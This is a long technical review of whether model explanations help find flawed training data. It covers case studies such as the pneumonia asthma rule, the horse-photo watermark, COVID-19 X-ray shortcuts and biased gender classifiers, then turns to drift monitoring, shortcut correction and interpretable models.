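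Evidence on model builders is limited. The students in the husky experiment had some training, and about half of Adebayo's participants had trained a model, but that study's medians combine experts and beginners. Correll and colleagues cite research in which even self-described AI experts habitually misinterpreted explanations or failed to understand them. Training may be necessary to recognise some flaws but is unlikely to be sufficient.

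In Adebayo's experiment, a general warning that something may be wrong helped only with concept scores, and even there it may have made people more suspicious of good models too. A more specific warning, such as "check whether it uses the hospital tag", should work much better, but a reviewer who has been given it can also test the tag directly and so has less need for the explanation.

Explanations may be useful even if most people don't notice the flaw. Jabbour's experiment measures how well the average clinician did, which is what matters for the patient in front of them, but a hospital might need only one person to notice and report a problem to discover that a model's training data were bad. If 50 clinicians each had a 5% chance of noticing and reporting it, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

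The real chance is probably lower, because an explanation that misleads one clinician tends to mislead the others. A correct report may also arrive among many false alarms. In Correll's baseline group, 12 people complained about race or gender, but nobody in the whole experiment could correctly describe the rule. Those complaints would give a developer good reason to investigate, but the developer would still have to test the model to find out what was wrong with it.

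## How flaws in real models were found

In most of those experiments, the researchers had built the flaw themselves, so they knew what a reader should notice. Accounts of real models with unintended flaws can show what led people to discover a problem. The useful questions about each case are what was wrong with the data, what first revealed it, whether an explanation was necessary, and whether the model was already in use. The best-known cases date from 2015 to 2021, but researchers still cite several of them as evidence that explanations catch bad data.

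### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results.

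The project also tried a method that produces rules people can read. One of its rules was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from people who badly needed it.

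The trouble with the data was that they recorded what happened to patients under the usual treatment. The models learned

P(death given the patient's features and the usual treatment)

but the decision depended on

P(death given the patient's features and being sent home).

For asthmatics these are very different, so whether the data are representative depends on what the model is for, even if the patients are the same. The slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022), *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer presumably wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get.

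None of the usual tests would have caught this. The held-out asthmatics had also been in intensive care, so the rule made the model more accurate on them. The model would also have passed subgroup testing on asthmatics, and external validation at a second hospital if that hospital treated asthmatics the same way. The error would have shown up in the death rate only if someone had sent asthmatics home and counted the deaths. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to collect better data. Reading the model revealed the problem, although a doctor who asked how hospitals treat asthmatics might have foreseen it without any model.

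The project had been planning a clinical trial, and the neural networks were strong candidates for it. Its researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had certainly learned it too. In the slides for another talk, Caruana (2017) says only that they "probably" had. The researchers inferred this from the rule learner, but they could have tested it on the networks by changing the asthma entry in a few patients' records and seeing whether the output changed.

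The team knew several ways to fix the networks' asthma error, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it from negative to positive or zero. The project went ahead only with models that people could read.

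Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, which covers 14,199 patients with 46 features each. They used an interpretable model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

where g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which effects add up. Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk, and each f_ij is a heatmap for a pair of features. Readers can look at all 56 terms. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest, which averages many decision trees (0.846).

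The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before removing these terms from the model. The heart rate curve looked odd because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Rates in that range were apparently considered normal and entered as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

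This worked well with 56 terms. A second model in the same paper had 3,956 features and predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues looked at only the six most important terms for each of three patients, so they could easily have missed a dangerous term further down the list.

### A watermark on horses and a border round aeroplanes

The best-known flaw found with saliency maps is the watermark on photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Both classifiers were excellent at recognising horses in the held-out test.

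To explain their answers, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each unit's score among the units that fed it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

Here R_j is the score of unit j, and z_ij is how much unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a score of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. At the end, the pixels' scores add up to the classifier's output.

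The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph. When the team cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell sharply, but the neural network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This test is better evidence than the map that the classifier relied on the tag. The 2026 experiment with cats and dogs showed that maps can highlight a watermark whether or not a network has learned to use it as a shortcut.

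No held-out test could have exposed the tag, because the test photographs came from the same collection. Anyone who had paged through the horse pictures would have seen it every few images, without needing an explanation of the classifier. But Lapuschkin and colleagues remark that people typically never look through such a collection exhaustively, and the map gave them a reason to look at one part of it.

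Reading maps one at a time is slow, so the team also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link the maps that resemble one another, and use the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to divide them into groups.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

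If the maps fell into four unconnected groups, the first four eigenvalues would be 0 and the jump would come at the fifth. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, the analysis found four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

The same analysis found a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the borders of non-square ones. In aeroplane images the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The team had already inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing the flaw. Both models were research exercises on a public benchmark, so no high-stakes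 decisions depended on them.

### COVID-19: a failed test, then an explanation

The problem with the COVID-19 X-ray models first appeared when similar models were tested on images from a new source. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks of the same type on similar data, rather than auditing the published models themselves. These replicas did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team also trained models on the Spanish data, expecting them to learn fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These models also did well on images from their own source and badly on images from elsewhere.

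DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the drop. One was that complex models might be especially prone to learning shortcuts, but simpler models, including a logistic regression, did no better on outside images. The other was that the labels might mean different things in different datasets. Images in scientific articles are likely to show visible signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. The drop remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

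The team then used saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, the arrows on published figures, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. As a second kind of explanation, the team trained generative networks to make a negative X-ray resemble a positive one, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

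Experiments supported both findings. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the models' scores in the expected directions, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, although a patient's position in the image has nothing to do with infection.

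The maps were useful because they drew attention to the patient's position, one of the shortcuts that can go undetected in an external test. Nobody needed them to discover that the models failed, and anyone who knew that the positive and negative images came from different sources could have suspected why. DeGrave and colleagues identified other such shortcuts, including the direction of the X-ray beam, by training networks to recognise them. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

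The models do not seem to have been used to diagnose patients. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, described them as "potential tools".

### Pneumonia models across hospitals

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study shows how much testing can reveal without any explanation. The network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai did worse at Indiana than at those hospitals, but its AUC of 0.815 was still the highest of any network tested there. A network trained only on NIH images scored 0.725 and one trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.756, although the Indiana figures are too imprecise to rank the networks. Someone who saw only the three Indiana scores would have picked the network that used the shortcut.

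One warning was that the network scored lower on outside images than the 0.931 it scored on images from the training hospitals. A second warning, which required no outside data, was that the network scored higher on the two hospitals' pooled images than on either hospital's images alone. This can happen only if the network also gains from comparisons between the hospitals. Any developer who has recorded where each test image came from can make this check in minutes. Zech and colleagues tried their simplest check, ranking images by hospital alone, only after external review of their analysis.

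In three of five comparisons, networks performed significantly worse at unfamiliar hospitals than at familiar ones. The two networks that were each trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse at Indiana. The Mount Sinai network may still have relied on shortcuts, because 41.1% of the hospital's portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, against 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network can detect which department an X-ray came from. Heatmaps helped to illustrate how a network recognises a hospital, but the discovery didn't depend on them. The study simulated a screening programme and didn't affect any patient's care.

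### Commercial gender classifiers

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a photographed face as male or female. This task is less consequential than the face recognition that has since led to lawsuits, but both use similar methods.

The obstacle was that existing test collections had the same gap that the training data might have. In IJB-A, a benchmark from the American government, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin-type labels. In April and May 2017 they ran all three products on the photographs, with these error rates:

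| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on the mix of people in the test. If the test had the same mix of groups as the IJB-A benchmark and each group's error rate stayed the same, the overall error would be about 2% for Microsoft, 3% for Face++ and 5% for IBM. A company could truthfully report those figures without knowing that its product misclassified up to a third of darker-skinned women.

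Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the pattern of errors. They looked separately at the South African members, who had a wide range of skin types and whose pictures had consistent lighting and high resolution. The pattern was the same. Microsoft's software made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

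None of the companies disclosed its training data, so a coverage gap is only a reasonable inference. Testing found the disparity, and explanations probably would not have. A saliency map of a misclassified woman's face might have highlighted her jaw or hair, which a gender classifier could plausibly use. Explanations could have helped find the cause afterwards. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the only cause, and that it may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

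### Cost in place of illness

A health-care algorithm is a useful comparison because its main fault was the choice of label, which a more representative sample would not have corrected. American health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

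The product used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But the health system spends less on Black patients, partly because they have unequal access to care. Suppose two people have the same illness, but one costs $6,000 a year and the other costs $3,000 because they can't easily see a doctor. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first person higher. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting it would raise their share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

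The algorithm was already affecting millions of patients when the evidence emerged from comparing its scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, a separate measure of health. A feature attribution would have explained the predicted cost, and might well have listed past appointments and prescriptions, which look like sensible signs of poor health. The definition of the label was the most informative thing to read, because someone who knew that the software predicted cost could have guessed at the problem, though not at its size.

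### More recent checks

Testing still uncovers unexpected failures, sometimes within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) evaluated a COVID-19 X-ray model at the University of Chicago. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original test data, taken from a collection of 9,860 patients that ran to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second collection of 5,893 patients that ran to January 2022.

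The researchers looked for the cause by changing the training, which did not involve explaining any predictions. They retrained the model on the newer data, adjusted the existing model to those data, and penalised large weights to discourage memorising. They also redrew the original training set 200 times, which shows how much the first score depended on a lucky split.

Other researchers inspect the data without waiting for a model to fail. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "detectives", classifiers that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones, with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the collection contains that shortcut. The method can find only shortcuts for which someone has built a detective. COVIDx, an early public collection from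 computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither.

In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced AutoQC, a free set of programs that checks large collections of chest X-rays before training and suggests which ones a person should look at. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review had found a lack of clinically viable X-ray and scan models, and the paper names shortcut learning as a major reason for that lack.

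### The cases together, and the ones nobody published

| Case | What was wrong | What first revealed it | Was an explanation necessary? | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | Deaths recorded under treatment that the decision could remove | Reading a rule-based model | Reading a model nearly was, but it wasn't the opaque one | No, a trial was planned |
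| Horses and aeroplanes (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | Source tags and filled-in borders | Attribution maps, single and then grouped | Useful; looking through the photographs could have shown the tag | No |
| COVID-19 X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | Positive and negative images from different sources | External validation | Not to detect the failure, but it helped to find a shortcut that the test could miss | Apparently not |
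| Pneumonia X-rays (Zech and colleagues) | Very different pneumonia rates at the two hospitals | External validation | No | No |
| Gender from faces (Buolamwini and Gebru) | Probably too few darker-skinned women | Subgroup testing | No | Yes |
| Need for extra care (Obermeyer and colleagues) | Cost as the label for illness | Comparing scores with actual health | No | Yes |
| COVID-19 X-rays over time (Shenouda and colleagues) | Not established by the drop itself | Testing on a newer collection | No | Research model |

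All four products in use, the three gender classifiers and the health-care algorithm, failed outsiders' tests, and discovering these failures did not require an explanation. The seven cases in the table were chosen because they were famous or convenient, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate for either method.

Researchers write a paper when an explanation reveals a watermark, but seldom when they look at a hundred maps and see nothing odd, so the published discoveries don't show how often inspecting explanations works. If the literature contains 20 such discoveries, researchers might have inspected 40 flawed models and found the flaw in half of them, or inspected 2,000 and found it in 1%. The method would be well worth relying on in the first case and close to useless in the second.

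A few failures to spot flaws are on record, mostly because the same people later found the flaws with a better method. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the aeroplane borders when they inspected the maps by hand. Researchers on the 1990s project noticed the asthma pattern but not the ones for chest pain and chronic lung disease, even though their models were readable. In his 2017 slides, Caruana asks what other bad patterns the rule learner had missed, which nobody can answer until someone finds another.

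More often, checking stops once an explanation looks reassuring. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* (2022) reports a model about as accurate as a radiologist. It presents heatmaps of three slices, one from a patient with ordinary pneumonia and two from patients with COVID-19, as evidence that the model attends to relevant places. The model may be sound, but three sensible-looking heatmaps would be easy to find for many flawed models too, so they hardly help a reader tell whether this one is flawed.

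Selection also affects reports of testing, since a dramatic drop in accuracy is easier to publish than a small one. But studies that test models tend to report how many comparisons they made and how many found no problem. Zech and colleagues found none in two of their five comparisons, and a study on detecting shortcuts found none in three of its four collections. An equivalent figure for explanations would require reviewers to inspect real models that had already failed external or subgroup tests alongside sound models, without knowing which were which.

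## Monitoring, retraining and interpretable models

Finding a flaw in the training data protects people only if someone acts on it. A hospital or lender has to withdraw, restrict or correct the model, and then keep checking it, because data that match the patients or applicants today may not match them next year. Explanations could help to check and correct the model. Two alternatives are more thorough testing and models that people can understand without an explanation.

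### Watching for changes in the attributions

A model's accuracy is hard to track when the right answers arrive long after its decisions or not at all, as often happens. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Monitoring software therefore often compares the distribution of inputs or predictions in use with the distribution in the training data. Comparing inputs can raise a false alarm when the model ignores the input that changed, and comparing predictions can miss two changes that push the predictions in opposite directions and cancel out.

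Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, propose comparing the attributions instead:

1. Train the model on labelled data as usual.
2. Calculate attributions, such as SHAP values, for held-back cases from the same source.
3. Calculate attributions for the new cases, which don't need labels.
4. Train a second classifier, the detector, to tell from a case's attributions whether the case is old or new.
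5. Measure the detector's AUC. If it is close to 0.5, the model is using the features of the new cases much as it used those of the old ones. If it is well above 0.5, something has changed, and the features that the detector relies on suggest what.

In a version of one of their examples, a lender's score is the sum of two numbers, one for income and one for savings. Among past applicants, income was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and savings between 1 and 2. Among new applicants, the ranges are swapped. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so a monitor that tracks only the scores detects no change. But with the old averages as the baseline, the attribution to income lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for past applicants and between 0.5 and 1.5 for new ones, so the detector can always tell the two groups apart.

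The attributions add up to the score minus a constant, so the distribution of scores can't change unless the distribution of attributions changes too. With enough data, monitoring the attributions should therefore catch every shift that monitoring the scores would catch.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same paper, includes experiments on artificial data. In one, the outcome depended on the product of two features, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 cases before and after the change, separate tests on the two features found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but their attributions had clearly changed (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for both).

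Testing each feature separately is a weak baseline, though. The preprint reports that a test on both features together also caught this shift, as did a test on the predictions. The test on the features raised a false alarm when an irrelevant feature moved, and the test on the predictions could not identify the features responsible. Monitoring attributions is therefore better than monitoring predictions mainly for diagnosis and in the rare cases where changes cancel out. The preprint also reports that attributions were more sensitive than inputs or predictions as the correlation grew. The detector in that comparison was a logistic regression. If the detector for the raw inputs was one too, it had little chance of catching the shift, because the average of each input never changed.

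Mougan and colleagues also tested the method on American census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from California and elsewhere. The detected change was smallest in California and largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most. Such results can suggest where to investigate, but the method measures how much the model's behavior changes, and the researchers say it cannot predict a loss of performance.

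The monitor also misses concept shift, in which the same inputs come to imply a different outcome, because the attributions can't change if the model and inputs haven't. It can miss a coverage gap in the same way. In the blood-test example, a clinic could fill up with patients from group B, and the monitor would not raise an alarm as long as the measurements had the same spread. It would do much better with the hospital tag, because the tag's attribution would drop at once at a hospital without tags. But that example treats the tag as a column in a table, the kind of data the method was designed for, and it is an open question whether the method would work on images.

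The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values also matters here. Conditional values can assign importance to a feature the model ignores, so a change in that feature could trigger the kind of false alarm the method is supposed to avoid.

### Explaining a change in the predictions

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, start from a change that someone has already noticed, such as a fall in a bank's approval rate, and ask which groups of applicants account for it. Suppose a model approves 90% of employed people with a high income, 50% of other employed people and 20% of people without a job. The applicants change as follows:

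| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are employed | 80% | 60% |
| Share of employed applicants with a high income | 50% | 75% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 56% |

The change in employment lowers the approval rate by 10 points if it comes first and by 12 if it comes second. Shapley values average over the two orders, which gives −11 points for employment and +7 for income. The net fall is only 4 points because these two changes in who is applying partly offset each other.

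For a single decision tree, the method accounts for the whole change in the average prediction. For a model made of many trees, it analyses each tree separately, picks the one that best accounts for the change and reports how much that tree leaves unexplained. Bewley and colleagues tested this on a 100-tree model that predicts the risk that a breast tumour is malignant. The average predicted risk was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The best tree left 0.4% of this change unexplained, compared with 31.2% for the worst. Most of the change came from an increase in the share of cases with a low score for one feature of the cell nucleus.

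Someone worried about a coverage gap can use the method to learn which groups are growing, and those are the groups to test first. The method doesn't show whether the new predictions are right, since a lower predicted risk could mean that the later tumours really were less dangerous.

### Why monitoring starts late

These methods compare the training data with the cases the model receives in use, so the first alarm usually comes after the model has already assessed some people. A hospital could shorten this delay by running a new model on last year's X-rays before anyone acts on its output, since the comparison doesn't need diagnoses. This test can't detect later changes, such as the arrival of a new scanner.

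Monitoring also uses the training data as the standard. If those data were misleading from the start, as with the asthmatics who survived pneumonia because of intensive care, monitoring will never raise an alarm as long as new patients resemble the earlier ones.

### Explanations that go stale

Stable attributions don't guarantee that a model is still performing well. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) trained models on several datasets, including COMPAS records and German credit data, and then tested them on versions with altered inputs. They report that SHAP's list of the most important features could stay the same while performance collapsed and false positives became more common in protected groups.

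This is consistent with the work on explanation shift, because the two teams compare different things. Zafar and colleagues rank the features by the average size of their attributions and check whether the top of the list has changed. If every attribution doubled, the ranking would stay the same, but a detector trained on the full set of attributions could pick up the change. The experiments show that a dashboard with only a ranked list of features is a poor alarm, but not how often a stable ranking hides a real failure, because most of the drift was noise that the researchers had added.

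They propose combining four warning signals and calling for an audit if any of them goes off. This should catch more problems but also produce more false alarms. If each signal independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, at least one would go off in about 19% of months. One of the signals estimates the model's accuracy from its own confidence, which works only if the two match. For example, predictions made with 80% confidence must be right about 80% of the time. This is likely to fail for a group that the model has not learned about.

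Explanations can also go out of date because the model changes. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a public collection of card transactions and divided the rest into four periods of 59,054 transactions each. In each period, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had changed significantly, but tests showed no sign that the chance of fraud for a given transaction had changed.

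The original detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. The five most important features' share of the total attribution only fell from 0.18 to 0.17, so anyone monitoring only how concentrated the explanations were would have missed the decline.

Ozechi then retrained the detector on each period and checked whether the old explanations still applied. The check replaces an explanation's five highest-ranked features with typical values and measures how much the model's score changes. The old explanations were still considerably relevant to the retrained models, but fresh ones were consistently more faithful. The gap stayed about the same from period to period.

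This is one study of one dataset, and it used an unusual kind of detector that learns to spot odd transactions without fraud labels. Still, the practical lesson seems sound. If a reviewer approves a model after reading 50 explanations and the developer then retrains it, those explanations describe a model no longer in use.

### Correcting the model

The most direct way to fix a coverage gap is to collect the missing cases. The developer has to know who is missing, find them and obtain correct labels, which can take years if the outcome is slow to appear.

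Reweighting the existing data is cheaper. If a group makes up 1% of the training data but 20% of the people in use, the developer can count each of its members about 25 times. This corrects the proportions but adds no information about the group, so a model trained on eight of its patients still has only those eight to learn from. Reweighting also doesn't solve the problem if the model can't distinguish the groups. In the blood-test example, giving the two groups equal weight would change the slope from 1.95 to 1.5, which is too low for group A and still too high for group B.

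More elaborate methods exist for shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five of them on images:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps most of the network as it is and retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network, giving extra weight to the groups on which it is doing worst.
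- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes that direction from every image's representation.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network to minimise (ordinary error) + λ·(sensitivity to the shortcut)², where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true answer has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data under its original label.

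A "group" is a combination of the true answer and the shortcut, such as healthy tissue from hospital A. Delzer and Bender deliberately made most of their datasets difficult, with 800 training images and only eight in each rare group. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst. The table shows the results on the medical images. For the tissue samples, the task was to detect breast cancer that had spread, and the shortcut was the colour cast of each hospital's images. For the ovarian follicles, the task was to judge maturity, and the shortcut was size.

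| Method | What someone must supply | Tissue, two rare groups | Tissue, one rare group | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 9.2% | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| DFR | Shortcut labels for some images from every group | 23.0% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | Shortcut labels for all training and validation images | 53.9% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| P-ClArC | Shortcut labels for a representative subset | 62.6% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
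| RR-ClArC | Shortcut labels for a representative subset | 68.7% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CFKD | A teacher who can judge altered images | 45.9% | 36.2% | 66.7% |

Most of the corrections helped, often substantially, but even the best in each column left 24% to 31% of the worst group misclassified. No method was best in every column. The ties in the last column probably mean little, since the smallest follicle group had only about a dozen test images. DFR did best in that column, where it could retrain on 93 images per group instead of eight, which suggests that more cases from the rare groups matter at least as much as the choice of method.

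Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and that CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD looks stronger on their other images, which were of simple squares and celebrity faces. On one set of faces with a misleading watermark, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 84.4%. Some caution is in order, because Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The teacher in the experiments was a model trained on data in which every group was equally common, and a hospital that had such data could simply use that model. The teacher is meant to represent a human expert. This is reasonable for tissue samples, since a pathologist can tell whether an altered image shows cancer, but nobody can tell from an altered criminal record whether that person would have reoffended.

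The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with spectral relevance analysis, the technique that revealed the padding around the aeroplanes by grouping attribution maps. They could not get usable labels for four of their nine datasets. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they had to pick out the groups by eye, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done the same.

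Bad labels can make the correction harmful. On the tissue images with one rare group, worst-group accuracy with these labels was 38.6% for Group DRO, 32.2% for P-ClArC and 34.7% for RR-ClArC, all below the uncorrected model's 42.1%. DFR reached 57.5%.

The explanations did find other patterns. They grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and some faces by background colour. These may have been additional, unintended shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender lacked the labels to check.

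The shortage of rare cases also made the last step less reliable, when the developer chooses between many corrected versions of a model by testing them on validation data. In most of these datasets, each rare group had only two validation images. A version's measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a version could be chosen by luck.

If the training data contain no images of a group, DFR and Group DRO can't run, but CFKD can because it creates images for that group by altering others. This may work when the missing group combines features that appear separately in the training images, such as a smile and a faint watermark. It is much less promising if the missing people differ from everyone else in a way that no training image shows.

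### Testing instead of explaining

Some researchers think effort should go into testing models rather than explaining their predictions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made this case for medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that an explanation of a single prediction leaves the doctor to work out what it means, and that doctors will tend to assume the model used the same features of the highlighted area that they would have used. The explanation itself isn't guaranteed to be right, so it can't confirm that the prediction is.

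They point out that doctors already use drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs are safe and effective. They think thorough validation inside and outside the hospital that developed a model, including tests on different groups of patients, is a more direct way to establish that it works. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour over many cases. The experiments with clinicians and the audits of real models suggest something similar.

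The obvious reply is that tests need labelled cases, which are often lacking for the very groups most at risk. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a model misses a disease in a group that makes up 1% of its patients. It expects a miss rate of about 10% and wants to know the rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 385

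where p is the expected rate and d is the margin of error. These must all be people who have the disease. If 5% of the group has it, the hospital needs 385 / 0.05 = 7,700 members of the group, and to find them among randomly chosen patients it would have to examine 770,000 people. If it has recorded who belongs to the group, it can look for them directly and examine only the 7,700.

This makes it hard to measure a miss rate precisely, but a hospital needs far fewer cases to detect a very high one. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for most patients and 40% for the rare group. Twenty labelled cases from that group would include at least four errors about 98% of the time. If the group's error rate were really 5%, this would happen less than 2% of the time. So a small test can detect a large coverage gap, though not a small one. Two cases, as in those validation sets, are too few even for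 this, because a model with a 77% error rate would still get both right about one time in 20.

A shortage of labels is also a better reason to use explanations when the concern is a shortcut than when it is a coverage gap. Explanations for a few dozen unlabelled images may reveal a shortcut, but explanations may not show a coverage gap at all.

### Models that people can read

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so nobody would need the opaque version. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the reader can't know whether a given case is in the other 10%.

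Many people accept this but still prefer an opaque model because they expect it to be more accurate. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age, past arrests or test results. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She adds that people who can read a model notice and correct errors in the data, so the final system may be more accurate. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well.

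The evidence on whether readable models are less accurate is mixed. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, neural networks clearly beat logistic regression, but two decades later Caruana's readable curves slightly outperformed a random forest. The loss of accuracy may therefore depend on which readable model the developer tries, and finding a good one can take time and skill. However, Mougan and colleagues describe boosted decision trees as the state of the art for data in tables, and these usually combine far too many trees for anyone to read.

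Such comparisons can also overstate the opaque model's accuracy. Shortcuts can raise its score on held-out data, so some of the accuracy a developer loses by choosing a readable model may not have lasted in use. When Zech and colleagues made the pneumonia rates in their data from two hospitals very different, the network's score rose on held-back images but fell on images from Indiana. Stopping the network from using the hospital as a shortcut would look like a serious loss of accuracy on the held-out test.

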